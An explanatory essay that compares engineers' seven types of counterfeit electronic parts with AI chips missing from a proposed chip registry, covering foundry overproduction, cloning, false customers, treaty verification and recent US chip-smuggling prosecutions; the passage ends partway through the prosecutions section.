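# Overproduced and cloned dies: which kinds of counterfeit chip resemble unregistered AI chips

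## How AI chips are made, and what "counterfeit" and "unregistered" mean

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Data centres use thousands of the most powerful ones, each with its own stacks of fast memory. Only a few companies design such chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, and several researchers have proposed that a public body keep a list of every such chip and its holder. An unregistered chip is a working chip that is missing from that list.

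There is little direct evidence about unregistered AI chips, partly because no register of AI chips exists yet. Counterfeit electronic parts are much better documented. Engineers sort them into seven types, from used parts that dealers sell as new to extra chips that a factory makes in secret. The question is which of these types most resemble an AI chip that a government or treaty body does not know exists, and whether overproduced and cloned dies come closest.

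### From design file to shipped chip

Engineers describe a chip's circuit in code, and software turns the code into a layout file, usually in a format called GDSII, that specifies the exact shapes in every layer of silicon and metal. Some companies design chips and also own the factories. Others, as ACM Queue explains, are "fabless" and send the finished file to another company's factory. Even before then, the design rarely stays in one place. Designers license ready-made circuit blocks from outside vendors, and *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) points out that the code is often turned into a layout at several sites, sometimes in different countries. Several firms may therefore hold parts of the design before any chips are made.

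The designer then contracts with a foundry, hands over the layout and pays for a set of masks. Each mask is a plate carrying the pattern of one layer of the circuit, and the foundry uses the set to print the circuit layer by layer onto a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. Each complete circuit on the wafer is a die, and a few dozen of the largest AI dies fit on one wafer. Once the foundry has the masks, it has all it needs to make the chip, and nothing in the masks limits it to the quantity in the contract. The foundry knows how many wafers it started and finished, but the designer knows only how many it ordered and received.

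The next step is wafer test, in which a machine touches each die with fine needles and runs electrical checks to find the ones that work. The yield is the share of dies that work well enough to use. According to the University of Florida's *Hardware Metering* (2018), a set of lecture slides, the foundry "decides/predicts" the yield. Which dies count as usable is partly a matter of judgment, since designers of large chips routinely switch off a faulty block and sell the rest as a working part.

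A designer can calculate how many dies fit on a wafer, but not how many of them work. If a foundry gets 45 good dies from a wafer and reports 40, the designer will take the other five for scrap. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor describe this route to overproduction, in which the foundry hides its true yield and sells the surplus. A large designer has some check on the reported yield because it normally writes the test program and receives results for individual dies, but the test machines are usually at another company's site. NVIDIA, which dominates the market for AI chips, warns investors in its *2026 Annual Report* that depending on outside firms to make, assemble, test and package its products reduces its control over quantity and yields.

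Wafer test is also the earliest practical time to give a die an identity, most simply a serial number. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, describes the factory writing a globally unique 256-bit number into write-once memory. The factory does this early in manufacturing, for example at wafer test, so that staff can track the device through later steps.

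Anyone who can read a chip's number can copy it, so many designs add a secret key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the procedure for Caliptra, a security block that companies can build into their own processors. The test machine checks the die, programs a first batch of codes into its fuses (tiny links that a current can change once, permanently), and tests it again. It then moves the die into a manufacturing state and programs a unique secret. The chip produces a request for an identity certificate, and the tester forwards the request to a secured key server, which checks it and signs the certificate. If the foundry does not also control the server, the server's log provides a second count of the chips that does not depend on the foundry's yield figure.

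NVIDIA burns a private key into the fuses of every H100, a data-centre processor released in 2022, and keeps the matching public key so that it can issue the device's certificate. The newer Blackwell generation also has a fused key (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). It is less clear exactly where the key is burned in. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) draws on NVIDIA's patents and places this step during silicon manufacturing, which could mean the foundry's test floor or the packager's.

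*Secure provisioning of semiconductor chips in untrusted manufacturing factories* (Huang, Chou and Woo, 2019), a patent owned by NVIDIA, describes building a private set of keys into a chip's start-up memory so that an untrusted factory can load further secrets safely. For the trays that hold its network switches, NVIDIA has certificate authorities for individual manufacturing facilities, so a certificate can identify the plant that issued it. A die that misses these steps has no valid certificate, but it may still be able to compute, depending on its design.

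After wafer test, the foundry sends the wafers to a packager, known in the industry as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company. The packager saws each wafer into dies, mounts the good ones in packages and tests them again. AI chips require an extra step because the package holds memory as well as the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, in stacks of memory dies beside the processor die.

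NVIDIA buys this memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, gets its wafers from foundries such as TSMC and Samsung, and joins the pieces with a technique called CoWoS. In CoWoS, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. TSMC developed the technique and does much of this packaging itself, so for many AI chips the foundry also does the packaging. A bare die is not yet an AI chip, and anyone who wanted to finish one in secret would also need memory and a packaging line.

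The packager can do its job without the full layout, but it holds the physical dies and is the party that counts how many arrive, how many break and how many pass final test. Like the foundry, it can therefore report losses that never happened and build chips from the dies it claims to have lost.

In the last step, contract manufacturers mount the chips on boards. NVIDIA's include Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. The finished products then go to server makers, cloud companies and distributors. This is usually the first sale of the finished chip, weeks or months after the die first worked on a tester. Companies in the chain hold all the counts up to this point, and each relies on its neighbours' figures for the steps it does not perform itself.

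### What makes a part counterfeit

No definition of a counterfeit part has universal acceptance, as the Semiconductor Industry Association (2013), the American trade body, conceded in *Winning the Battle Against Counterfeit Semiconductor Products*. The most useful starting point comes from the US Commerce Department. In 2007 the Navy's aviation command suspected that counterfeit and defective electronics were getting into weapon systems, and it asked the department to investigate. The outcome was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010). For that study, an electronic part was counterfeit if it was not genuine for any one of five reasons:

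- It is an unauthorized copy.
- It does not match the original manufacturer's design, model or performance standards.
- The original manufacturer did not make it, or unauthorized contractors did.
- It is the original manufacturer's own product, but it is off-specification, defective or used, and somebody is selling it as new or working.
- Its markings or its papers are incorrect or false.

The bureau made this definition broad to include the views of different parts of the supply chain, and it noted that industry definitions are typically narrower. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought the wording excellent but rather long, and preferred a version that experts from six industry associations had agreed on. Under that version, counterfeiting means fraudulently making, altering, distributing or offering a product that the seller represents as genuine.

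The short definition requires fraud, which in practice means that someone is trying to fool a buyer. Under the Commerce definition, a part can be counterfeit simply because of who made it. Extra chips from an authorized foundry are hard to classify even under the Commerce definition, because the foundry has permission to make the chip but not in that quantity. They probably fit best under "unauthorized copy."

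In *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014) adopted the Commerce definition, examined where the supply chain is weak, and identified seven types of counterfeit. The table lists each type with a hypothetical example.

| Type | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip that someone takes off an old board and sells as new | A dealer buys scrap servers, heats the boards until the chips come loose, cleans them and offers them as factory stock |
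| Remarked | A chip whose printed label someone has changed to claim another identity or grade | A broker sands "commercial" off a chip and prints a military part number |
| Overproduced | A chip that a foundry, packager or test site with access to the design makes beyond what the contract allows | A designer orders 10,000 chips; the foundry makes 10,500 and keeps quiet about 500 |
| Out-of-specification or defective | A chip that failed its tests and that someone sold anyway | A worker takes a bin of rejects from the test floor and sells it to a broker |
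| Cloned | A copy of a design that someone makes without the owner's permission, from stolen files or by reverse engineering | A rival obtains a stolen layout and orders chips from a different foundry |
| Forged documentation | A part that travels with false papers about its origin, tests or compliance | A seller attaches the genuine test certificate of one batch to chips from another |
| Tampered | A chip that someone has altered in its circuit, package or firmware so that it behaves differently | An attacker adds a hidden circuit that shuts the chip down at a chosen moment |

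Shorter lists leave out the tampered type. The abstract of Guin and colleagues' paper lists only six types, and tampered parts appear in the body. This may be because tampering is usually done for sabotage or spying, while the other six types are mostly ways to make money from a part.

The categories overlap. A recycled chip is usually relabeled, which makes it remarked as well. An overproduced chip may have skipped some of the designer's required tests, so it may also be out of specification without anyone knowing. Definitions of overproduction also differ. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor define it as *selling* components outside the contract, whereas the 2014 taxonomy bases its definition on unauthorized actors' ability to *make* chips outside the contract, which they can then sell. The difference matters little for ordinary parts, because the extra chips are made to be sold. It could matter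 a good deal for AI chips, because a factory's owner, or the government behind it, might prefer to use the extra chips rather than sell them.

The types also enter the supply chain at different points. According to Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, cloning and tampering can begin as early as the design stage, while overproduction begins at the foundry or the packager. Recycled parts come from used or discarded systems. Parts sold by distributors may include all seven types.

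### Chip registries and the chips they would lack

A chip registry is a record of each AI chip and its holder, kept by or for a regulator or treaty body. *OHGOOD: A coordination body for compute governance* proposes an international non-profit to maintain a similar register of AI chips and their owners and keep it accurate and up to date. An unregistered chip is a working AI chip that is missing from the record the authorities rely on. The term excludes scrapped dies that don't work and chips recorded under the wrong address.

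That last exclusion removes most of what people call chip smuggling. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a case in which a reseller supplied 2,400 AI chips to a Malaysian shell company that the smuggler had created. The chips were staged in a data centre there for inspectors, then sent to China. They came from the ordinary trade, so the maker had counted them and the seller had a record of the order, but the record became false when the chips moved. Moving a genuine, recorded chip to a user or place that the rules forbid is called diversion.

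*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate does not indicate how many chips, if any, were never recorded.

How many chips a registry lacks depends heavily on when its record starts. If chips are registered at first sale, when the seller reports the serial number and the buyer, the registry will lack any chip that is never sold. That includes surplus dies that a foundry secretly made and had packaged for its own use, and finished chips stolen from a packager's store. Chips can also go unregistered without any dishonesty. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips for their own services, and a chip that goes straight from the packager to its designer's data centre may never be sold as a finished product.

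A registry could start earlier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that factories report production volumes as well as sales. This would shrink the gap but not close it, because a factory that hides chips from its customer can also leave them out of its report to a regulator. Academics who proposed another registry, covered in eeNews Europe's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, warned of a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

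As of early December 2026, no worldwide registry of AI chips exists. The most advanced effort in the United States, the Chip Security Act, would require some means of checking a chip's location, such as inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself, but it does not address how many chips there are. It is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

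*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. In that version, the duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. So the bill, too, applies after a chip has entered commerce, and a die secretly taken from a plant would have no export declaration to trigger the duty.

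No registry of AI chips exists, so every AI chip today is literally unregistered, and the word needs a narrower meaning to be useful. A government that wants to know how many AI chips exist has to rely on designers' records of the wafers they ordered, the device keys they issued and the products they sold, along with any export paperwork. The closest thing at present to an unregistered chip is therefore a working chip that doesn't appear in its designer's records.

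## Comparing the definitions: which counterfeit types could create an unregistered AI chip

Guin and colleagues drew up their seven types with buyers in mind, so each type describes what is wrong with a part. A regulator with a chip registry mainly needs to know whether the list is complete. Four questions help to translate between the two:

- Does this type of counterfeiting add a working chip to the world's stock?
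- Was the chip ever in the maker's records? ("Maker" here means the designer, which orders the chip and sells it. The foundry nearly always knows what it made.)
- Does the counterfeiter need access to the design or the factory?
- Is the chip physically different from a genuine one?

A type of counterfeit can create an unregistered chip outright if it adds a working chip that was never in the records. Access affects who could do this, and physical differences affect whether an inspector could detect it by examining the chip.

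| Type | Adds a working chip? | In the maker's records? | Needs the design or the factory? | Physically different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overproduced | Yes | No, or only as a reported failure | Yes | No |
| Cloned | Yes | No | Yes: the design, and a factory able to make it | Perhaps slightly, if another foundry made it |
| Out-of-specification or defective | Yes, if the die works well enough to use | Yes, as scrap | Yes, or at least access to the scrap | Yes, it has a fault |
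| Recycled | No, unless the record lists the chip as destroyed | Yes | No | Yes, it is worn |
| Remarked | No | Yes | No | Only on the label |
| Forged documentation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tampered | No | Yes | Only for changes to the die itself | Yes |

Only overproduction and cloning produce new, working chips that are missing from the designer's records, so the claim passes this simple test. The countermeasures that Guin and colleagues reviewed fall into much the same groups. Hardware metering, which lets a designer count, identify or unlock each chip, works against overproduced and cloned parts, while wear sensors and special package inks work against recycled and remarked ones. This is only weak support for the claim, because metering is itself a kind of registry and would be expected to detect unregistered chips.

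*A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (Talukder, Ferdaus and Rahman, 2021) also lists seven categories, but it separates reverse-engineered chips from cloned ones and groups remarked chips with forged documents. The result would be the same under this scheme, since reverse engineering and cloning both add chips, while remarking and forging documents don't.

### Overproduced and cloned chips

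A foundry can overproduce in two ways. It can run extra wafers without telling the designer, who then has no record of those dies, or it can understate its yield, so that the designer's records wrongly list each hidden die as a failure. Guin and colleagues warn that a false yield could also get around hardware metering. Detecting extra wafers requires counting wafers or raw materials, while detecting a false yield requires seeing the test results or the scrap.

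Inspecting an overproduced chip would not expose it, since it comes from the same masks and production line as the genuine ones. In their tutorial *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits: Threats, Detection, and Avoidance* (2018), Chakraborty and Forte judge that existing inspection methods work well for recycled and remarked chips, and partly for defective, cloned and tampered ones. They put overproduced chips in neither group.

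An inspector can still look up the chip's ID in the designer's secured database, as Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor suggest. If there is no match, the chip is probably overproduced. A careful foundry could copy a valid ID onto the extra chip, but Koushanfar points out in *Hardware Metering: A Survey* (2011) that two chips would then have the same ID, which reveals the copying. Someone would have to find both chips to notice this, and that may never happen if the extra one is in a closed government facility.

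A cloner needs a factory as well as a design. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor write that cloners range from small entities to large organizations, which may be true of simple parts, but far fewer could clone a leading AI chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, an analysis of how countries could enforce agreements on AI, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today because the plant would be too large and complex. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns.

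So anyone cloning such a chip would probably have to order it from a known foundry, which would record the order under whatever name the customer gave. The clone would appear in the foundry's records but not in those of the design's rightful owner, so a registry would include it only if the foundry reported its records.

A clone from a different foundry might also be recognizable. Talukder and colleagues read the pattern of ones and zeros that each of 345 memory chips from five manufacturers showed when first switched on. This pattern depends partly on the chip's layout and the foundry's process. Their method used it to identify the manufacturer with an F1 score of 93% and the exact part number with an F1 score of 71% (F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms). The result is only suggestive for AI processors because the chips tested were plain memory chips, although processors contain the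 same kind of memory. A clone made from the stolen layout at the original foundry would presumably pass as genuine.

### Chips that the record lists as scrap

A die that fails its tests should be destroyed, though the designer may sell it as a lower grade. Rejected dies can still reach the market in several ways. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor describe foundries passing bad wafers to packagers, which turn them into finished parts, and thieves selling stolen rejects. Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues (2022) add in *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* that even at a trusted foundry, a rogue employee could ship defective chips.

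Whether a rejected die adds a working chip depends on the fault. An AI processor repeats the same few blocks many times, and designers sell dies with a faulty block switched off. A die could therefore fall below the designer's lowest grade and still be useful to someone who can't legally buy anything better. The record would list such a die as scrap.

Rescued rejects are hard to distinguish from overproduction by false yield because in both cases the designer's books list a die as scrap when it is actually in use. The only difference is whether the die really failed. Both cases fall between a chip with no record and a chip with a correct one. Unlike secret extra wafers, which leave no lead in the designer's books, a false scrap entry gives an investigator somewhere to start. The investigator can check the scrap's weight and destination, and compare the plant's failure rate with those of other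 plants.

Recycling normally moves a chip without adding one, except when a chip is falsely reported as destroyed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers this kind of cheating, in which chips are reported as melted down when they have not been, as part of working out how a treaty body could check countries' accounts of their AI chips. It suggests that inspectors watch the destruction, or that owners store old chips until nobody would want them. A chip that escaped destruction this way would be an ordinary used chip, but in practice it would be unregistered.

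Researchers disagree on how well tests can detect wear. Guin and colleagues report an experiment with 49 electrical measurements of each of 313 microprocessors, taken before and after the chips were aged under stress. A classifier trained only on new chips told new from aged without a mistake. *Silicon Dating* (2020) puts the best non-destructive electrical method at only 19.2% correct for recycled microcontrollers, because new chips differ so much from one another. The 313 chips shared one design and aged under controlled conditions, which probably made the task easier. The disagreement matters less for a registry than for a buyer, because a registry can match a chip to its entry by the number in its fuses, whereas wear shows only that someone has used the chip.

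### New labels, false papers and altered chips

Remarking changes the outside of the package but not the fuses. Counterfeiters usually mark chips up to a higher grade, but someone evading a registry would have a reason to mark them down and pass off a restricted AI processor as a model that the rules don't cover. If the registry records chips only at first sale, a chip falsely labeled before then might never enter it. This is the only way remarking could produce an unregistered chip, and starting the record earlier would prevent it. Electrical tests should also help. *Silicon Dating* describes them as a cheap way to catch chips marked above their true grade, and a chip that performs much better than its label indicates should stand out too.

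Forged documentation doesn't change the chip or the number of chips. If the documents name a false buyer, the registry has the right number of chips but the wrong holder for some of them.

Tampering doesn't change the number of unregistered chips either. A treaty might require every AI chip to have features such as a unique identifier or a means of reporting its location. Someone could disable these features, but the chip would still be registered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* therefore treats tampering as a separate problem from secret chips, with its own inspections.

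However, tampering could help conceal an unregistered chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a chip would use a private key to prove its location, and that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. The stolen key might also let an extra chip pose as a registered one.

### Chips that the designer orders and does not declare

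The comparison is weakest on the question of who is harmed. The engineering literature treats the designer as the victim, so the defences are meant to protect the designer. In the "secure split test" that Guin and colleagues describe, a chip does not work correctly until the designer sends it a key. The designer decides which chips pass, unlocks the ones it wants and keeps the list of valid IDs.

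Parties to an AI treaty would have good reason to suspect the designer as well. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips made for its own data centres and declares 90,000. Or suppose a government tells a national chip company and its foundry to make an extra batch for a military project and keep it out of the declaration. The undeclared chips are authorized copies that meet the designer's specification and come from an approved contractor. They are new and they work, and their labels and test papers are accurate, so none of the five clauses in the Commerce Department's definition applies to them. The trade associations' shorter definition doesn't apply either, because it requires a deceived buyer and there may be no buyer.

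Such chips would also pass every anti-counterfeiting test, because they are genuine. They would have valid keys and certificates, and a check against the designer's database would confirm them. The taxonomy has no name for this kind of authorized but undeclared production. It adds working chips and requires access to the design and the factory, which the people involved have by right. The chips are in the maker's private records and are missing only from the figures the maker gives to the authorities.

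This case matters because Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states would be the main threat to an international agreement on AI, and a state may have power over a designer, a foundry and a packager at once. The foundry that cheats its customer, which is the usual offender in the counterfeiting literature, could be the lesser problem.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives three ways to make AI chips in secret: under-report the output of declared machines, hide undeclared machines in a declared factory, or build an undeclared factory. Under-reported output looks like overproduction, but the designer could equally be responsible for it. The suggested checks would work in either case because they don't depend on the designer's honesty. They include instruments on the machines and monitoring of material purchases and of everything that leaves the site.

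Terms from nuclear inspection are useful for comparing these cases. Training slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) call a state's declaration correct if the declared material is where it should be, and complete if there is no undeclared material. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, explains that before the agency concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it must find no sign of diversion of declared material, misuse of declared facilities, or undeclared material and activities. Chip smuggling resembles diversion. An unreported batch at a known foundry resembles misuse of a declared facility, and the chips from it make the declaration incomplete.

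According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, an earlier version of that inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though the weapon programmes behind them all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. A chip registry built entirely from companies' own declarations would be similarly prone to missing undeclared chips.

This affects who should keep the count. A designer's count can expose a foundry that makes extra chips, and a foundry's count can expose a designer's undeclared order, since a foundry had to process the wafers. Neither count protects against cheating by the company that keeps it. Comparing the two works as long as the companies have opposed interests, which they usually do because extra chips on the market reduce the designer's sales. It doesn't work if they collude or if one government directs both.

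For that reason, some proposals bring in outsiders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would track new AI chips from production onwards and support each country's independent efforts to check on the other. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an international body that would collect the factories' reports and also audit supply chains. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting chip factories to determine how many chips they make and what kind.

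### The case for forged documentation

There is a serious argument that forged documentation is the counterfeit type closest to an unregistered AI chip, rather than overproduction or cloning. Someone who wants AI chips that the authorities can't trace can buy them from an honest foundry through a false customer, such as a shell company with a bank account, an address and a believable reason to buy. The chips arrive new and fully tested, with valid keys and the memory already attached, and only their paperwork is false. To overproduce the same chips, a conspirator would need a supply of memory and help from people on the production line, on the test floor and at the packager, any of whom might talk.

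The method has a precedent in the ordinary parts trade. Chakraborty and Forte summarize *Xilinx v. Flextronics* (2013), a dispute between a chip designer and a contract manufacturer. In their account, Flextronics bought 50,000 components at the low price that Xilinx gave a preferred customer, Airvana. Only 10,000 were for Airvana. Flextronics sold the other 40,000 to another customer, Checkpoint, at a higher price and kept the difference. All 50,000 parts were genuine, and Xilinx knew exactly how many it had sold but not who had most of them.

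A false customer can also get new chips made. Huawei obtained dies from TSMC this way, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary design firms to evade restrictions. In such a case, the foundry makes and counts every die correctly but misidentifies the customer. The rival view can therefore explain some additional chips as well as diverted ones.

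The available numbers also suggest that ownership is a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Those are all chips that researchers already believe to exist, so a gap of that size requires no secret production. (Outside researchers work from public sources, however, and a seller may well know a buyer that they don't.)

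Existing policy also focuses on the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes methods for checking where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for. This focus is weaker evidence than it looks, because an export-control agency deals with exported chips and would have little reason to count others.

Forged documentation is also an imperfect match. In the taxonomy, it means false papers about a part, which mislead the buyer about what the part is. A false customer misleads the seller or the regulator about who is buying, and may use real papers from a properly incorporated company.

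A more important difference is that an inspector can use a diverted chip's entry to check for it, by going to the listed site and asking to see it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes inspections in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random and check that the chips are there. It gives the number to check in a single round as log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N), where N is the number of chips on the list, M is the number missing and p is the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip.

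Suppose a registry lists a million chips and 10,000 of them are no longer where they should be. Checking about 230 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. A smuggler can still evade the check by leaving the chips in place until the inspection is over, as in the Malaysian case. But if the 10,000 chips had never been on the list, inspectors could check all million entries and find every listed chip in its place. They would have to find the extra chips by other means, such as counting the chips in a server room or searching rooms that supposedly contain none.

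The rival view is probably right about how most people evade the rules today, but overproduction and cloning are still the better guide to chips that a registry could not find from its own entries. The disagreement is partly about the definition of "unregistered". The definition used here excludes chips recorded under the wrong holder, which favours overproduction and cloning from the start. Anyone who thinks a registry has failed once it lists the wrong holder could reasonably prefer forged documentation as the guide.

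### Evidence that would decide between the views

The best evidence would come from AI chips that turn up where they shouldn't be. Investigators could read each chip's identity and compare it with the records of the designer and the foundry, and the result would usually point to one explanation:

- If the records show a sale to a company that no longer has the chip, or never really wanted it, a false customer is the likely cause.
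- If they list the die as scrap, somebody either hid the true yield or rescued a reject.
- If the designer has no entry, or the same identity belongs to another chip elsewhere, overproduction or cloning is likely.
- If the designer has an entry but left the chip out of its declaration, the production was authorized and undeclared.

If nearly all the chips could be traced to a sale, that would favour the rival view. However, the sample would be skewed towards chips with invoices, because investigators tend to find chips by following invoices and shipments. Investigators would also need a copy of the designer's database from before the investigation began, since a designer under suspicion could edit it.

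As a separate test, an auditor could compare the wafers, memory stacks and packaging capacity used for AI chips with the number of chips that companies declared. If the declared number fell short by more than ordinary scrap could explain, that would suggest hidden production. If the figures balanced but untraceable chips kept appearing, false customers would be the better explanation.

The answer could also change, because stricter checks on customers would make a corrupt foundry relatively more attractive. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could keep control of new production for now, because so few companies can make these chips. They think finding hidden existing chips will become unworkable first, as the computing needed for a violation falls. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. If they are right, false customers should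 account for most untraceable chips over the next few years.

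## Surveys, incident databases and prosecutions: what has been caught

Most cases caught so far involve old chips, altered labels or false papers, and very few involve secret production. Buyers and test laboratories report many used and relabelled parts, and American prosecutors have charged people with lying about where genuine Nvidia hardware was going. The implications for overproduction are less clear, because the people who found these cases had few ways to notice a surplus chip.

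### The Commerce Department's survey of 2005 to 2008

The Commerce Department's figures are now mainly of historical interest. Its Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 387 organizations for the 2010 study that supplied the five-part definition of a counterfeit: 83 component manufacturers, 98 distributors, 32 circuit-board assemblers, 121 defence contractors and subcontractors, and 53 parts of the Defense Department. Between 2005 and 2008, 152 of the organizations (39%) had encountered at least one counterfeit. The number of incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to an estimated 9,356 in 2008, though the bureau thought that better records, better testing and greater awareness might explain some of the rise.

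An incident could involve one part or a thousand. The bureau counted suspected counterfeits as well as confirmed ones, because some companies could not afford the tests to confirm them. Manufacturers reported 8,644 of the incidents in 2008, about 92%, although they were only a fifth of the respondents. Most of the parts sold for between $1 and $100, so this trade was very different from the one in AI processors.

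The questionnaire listed nine types of counterfeit, including unauthorized overruns of the manufacturer's product. Only a few respondents reported overruns, so the bureau left them off its charts. The charts do include working copies of original designs, which correspond roughly to clones. The bureau ranked these copies but did not print their exact share.

The ranking depends on the kind of part. Among discrete components, which are simple parts such as capacitors and diodes, working copies came second, behind fakes that didn't work at all. Among microcircuits, which include processors and memory, the most common type was a used chip relabelled as a new one of a higher grade. Judging by the order of the bars in the chart, working copies seem to have come last of the seven types, just below rejects from scrap. So the three types that could put a working chip outside the designer's records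 were all at or near the bottom for microcircuits.

The bureau attributed the difference between the two groups to price and technical complexity, which seems reasonable for copying. If working copies are common among diodes and rare among microcircuits, they should be rarer still among AI processors, which very few factories can make. The same reasoning doesn't apply to overruns, because a foundry that overproduces a chip already knows how to make it.

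How the respondents found their counterfeits matters more for overruns. In 2008, they discovered 2,377 incidents because a customer returned the part as defective or somebody noticed that it performed poorly, and another 929 because its markings, appearance or condition looked wrong. An extra chip from the authorized production line would normally show none of these signs. The bureau also listed an overrun at a contract manufacturer as one way a company might discover counterfeits, and this came last, at or close to zero.

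Many incidents probably went unrecorded. Among companies that had encountered counterfeits, 52% of manufacturers and 18% of board assemblers kept a database of them. Organizations reported 270 incidents to government authorities in 2008, about 3% of that year's total. Thirty-seven companies that had encountered counterfeits knew which authority to contact but did not contact any. The bureau concluded that its figures probably understated the problem.

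### The 80% figure and the ERAI reports

In 2014, Guin and colleagues wrote that recycled and remarked parts together account for more than 80% of counterfeit incidents, a figure they took from an earlier publication. They don't say which parts, buyers or years it covers. The figure roughly agrees with the Commerce Department's ranking for microcircuits, although respondents to the department's survey also reported many non-working fakes, which don't clearly belong in either category.

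The 80% is a share of detected counterfeits, and the true share could be a good deal lower. Guin and colleagues point out that many testing standards of the time mainly addressed recycled and remarked parts, and that none could detect every type of counterfeit. Laboratories that look for wear and altered labels will mostly find worn and relabelled parts.

More recent figures come from ERAI, a private organization that collects reports of suspect parts and shares them with its members. According to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*, ERAI reported 748 parts in 2025, 29.1% fewer than in 2024. The 2024 total of 1,055 was the highest since 2015, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, but 248 of those parts came from a single batch that the US government reported. Without that batch, the fall in 2025 was 7.4%.

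Even a small fall is surprising, because global semiconductor sales grew by more than 25% in 2025 and reports to ERAI have usually risen and fallen with sales. Akhoundov suggests that reports fell because about 35% of the growth came from high-end AI components, whose complexity and controls make them harder to counterfeit. This makes sense for clones and relabeled old chips. Complexity wouldn't stop overproduction, though, and export controls could make a surplus chip more valuable.

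ERAI's annual figures do not use Guin and colleagues' seven types. In 2025, ERAI classed 55% of the parts as suspect counterfeit, 31% as nonconforming (they failed some requirement, but there was too little evidence to suspect counterfeiting) and 13.5% as both. Akhoundov gives no figure for overproduction.

ERAI's reports also come from different sources than the Commerce survey's. In 2025, independent distributors made up 48% of the organizations reporting parts, test laboratories 32%, and original manufacturers only 4%. Distributors and laboratories can see that a chip is worn or mislabeled, but identifying a surplus chip requires comparing it with the designer's records, and designers rarely report to ERAI.

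Ordinary electrical tests miss many counterfeits, even ones that differ from genuine parts. Among the suspect counterfeits of 2025, 24% had passed electrical tests and 12% had failed them. Akhoundov thinks the proportion that passed is probably higher, because people often leave successful tests out of their reports. Other evidence, such as the look of the package, exposed the parts that passed, but an overproduced chip would usually lack such evidence.

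One example in the 2025 report comes closer to overproduction. Omnetics, a connector manufacturer, learned that distributors in China were offering more of its connectors than it had made. The surplus could have been copies or stock that didn't exist. Omnetics could recognize the problem by comparing quantities, without finding a fault in any connector. A designer could make the same comparison for AI chips if it learned how many were on offer.

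### The prosecutions over Nvidia hardware

The American prosecutions concern genuine products. Starting in November 2025, the Justice Department announced a series of cases against people it accuses of sending advanced AI chips to China without the required licence. The details below are allegations, except where defendants have pleaded guilty.

The first of these cases, in Tampa, involves Janford Realtor, an alleged front company. The Florida business never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that two US citizens and two Chinese nationals used the company to buy chips, prepared false paperwork and contracts, and sent 400 A100 processors to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten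 supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The department charged all four in November 2025.

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. A news report, Axios' *DOJ* (2025), quotes the Justice Department as saying that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of hardware. Prosecutors charged two other men after the pleas.

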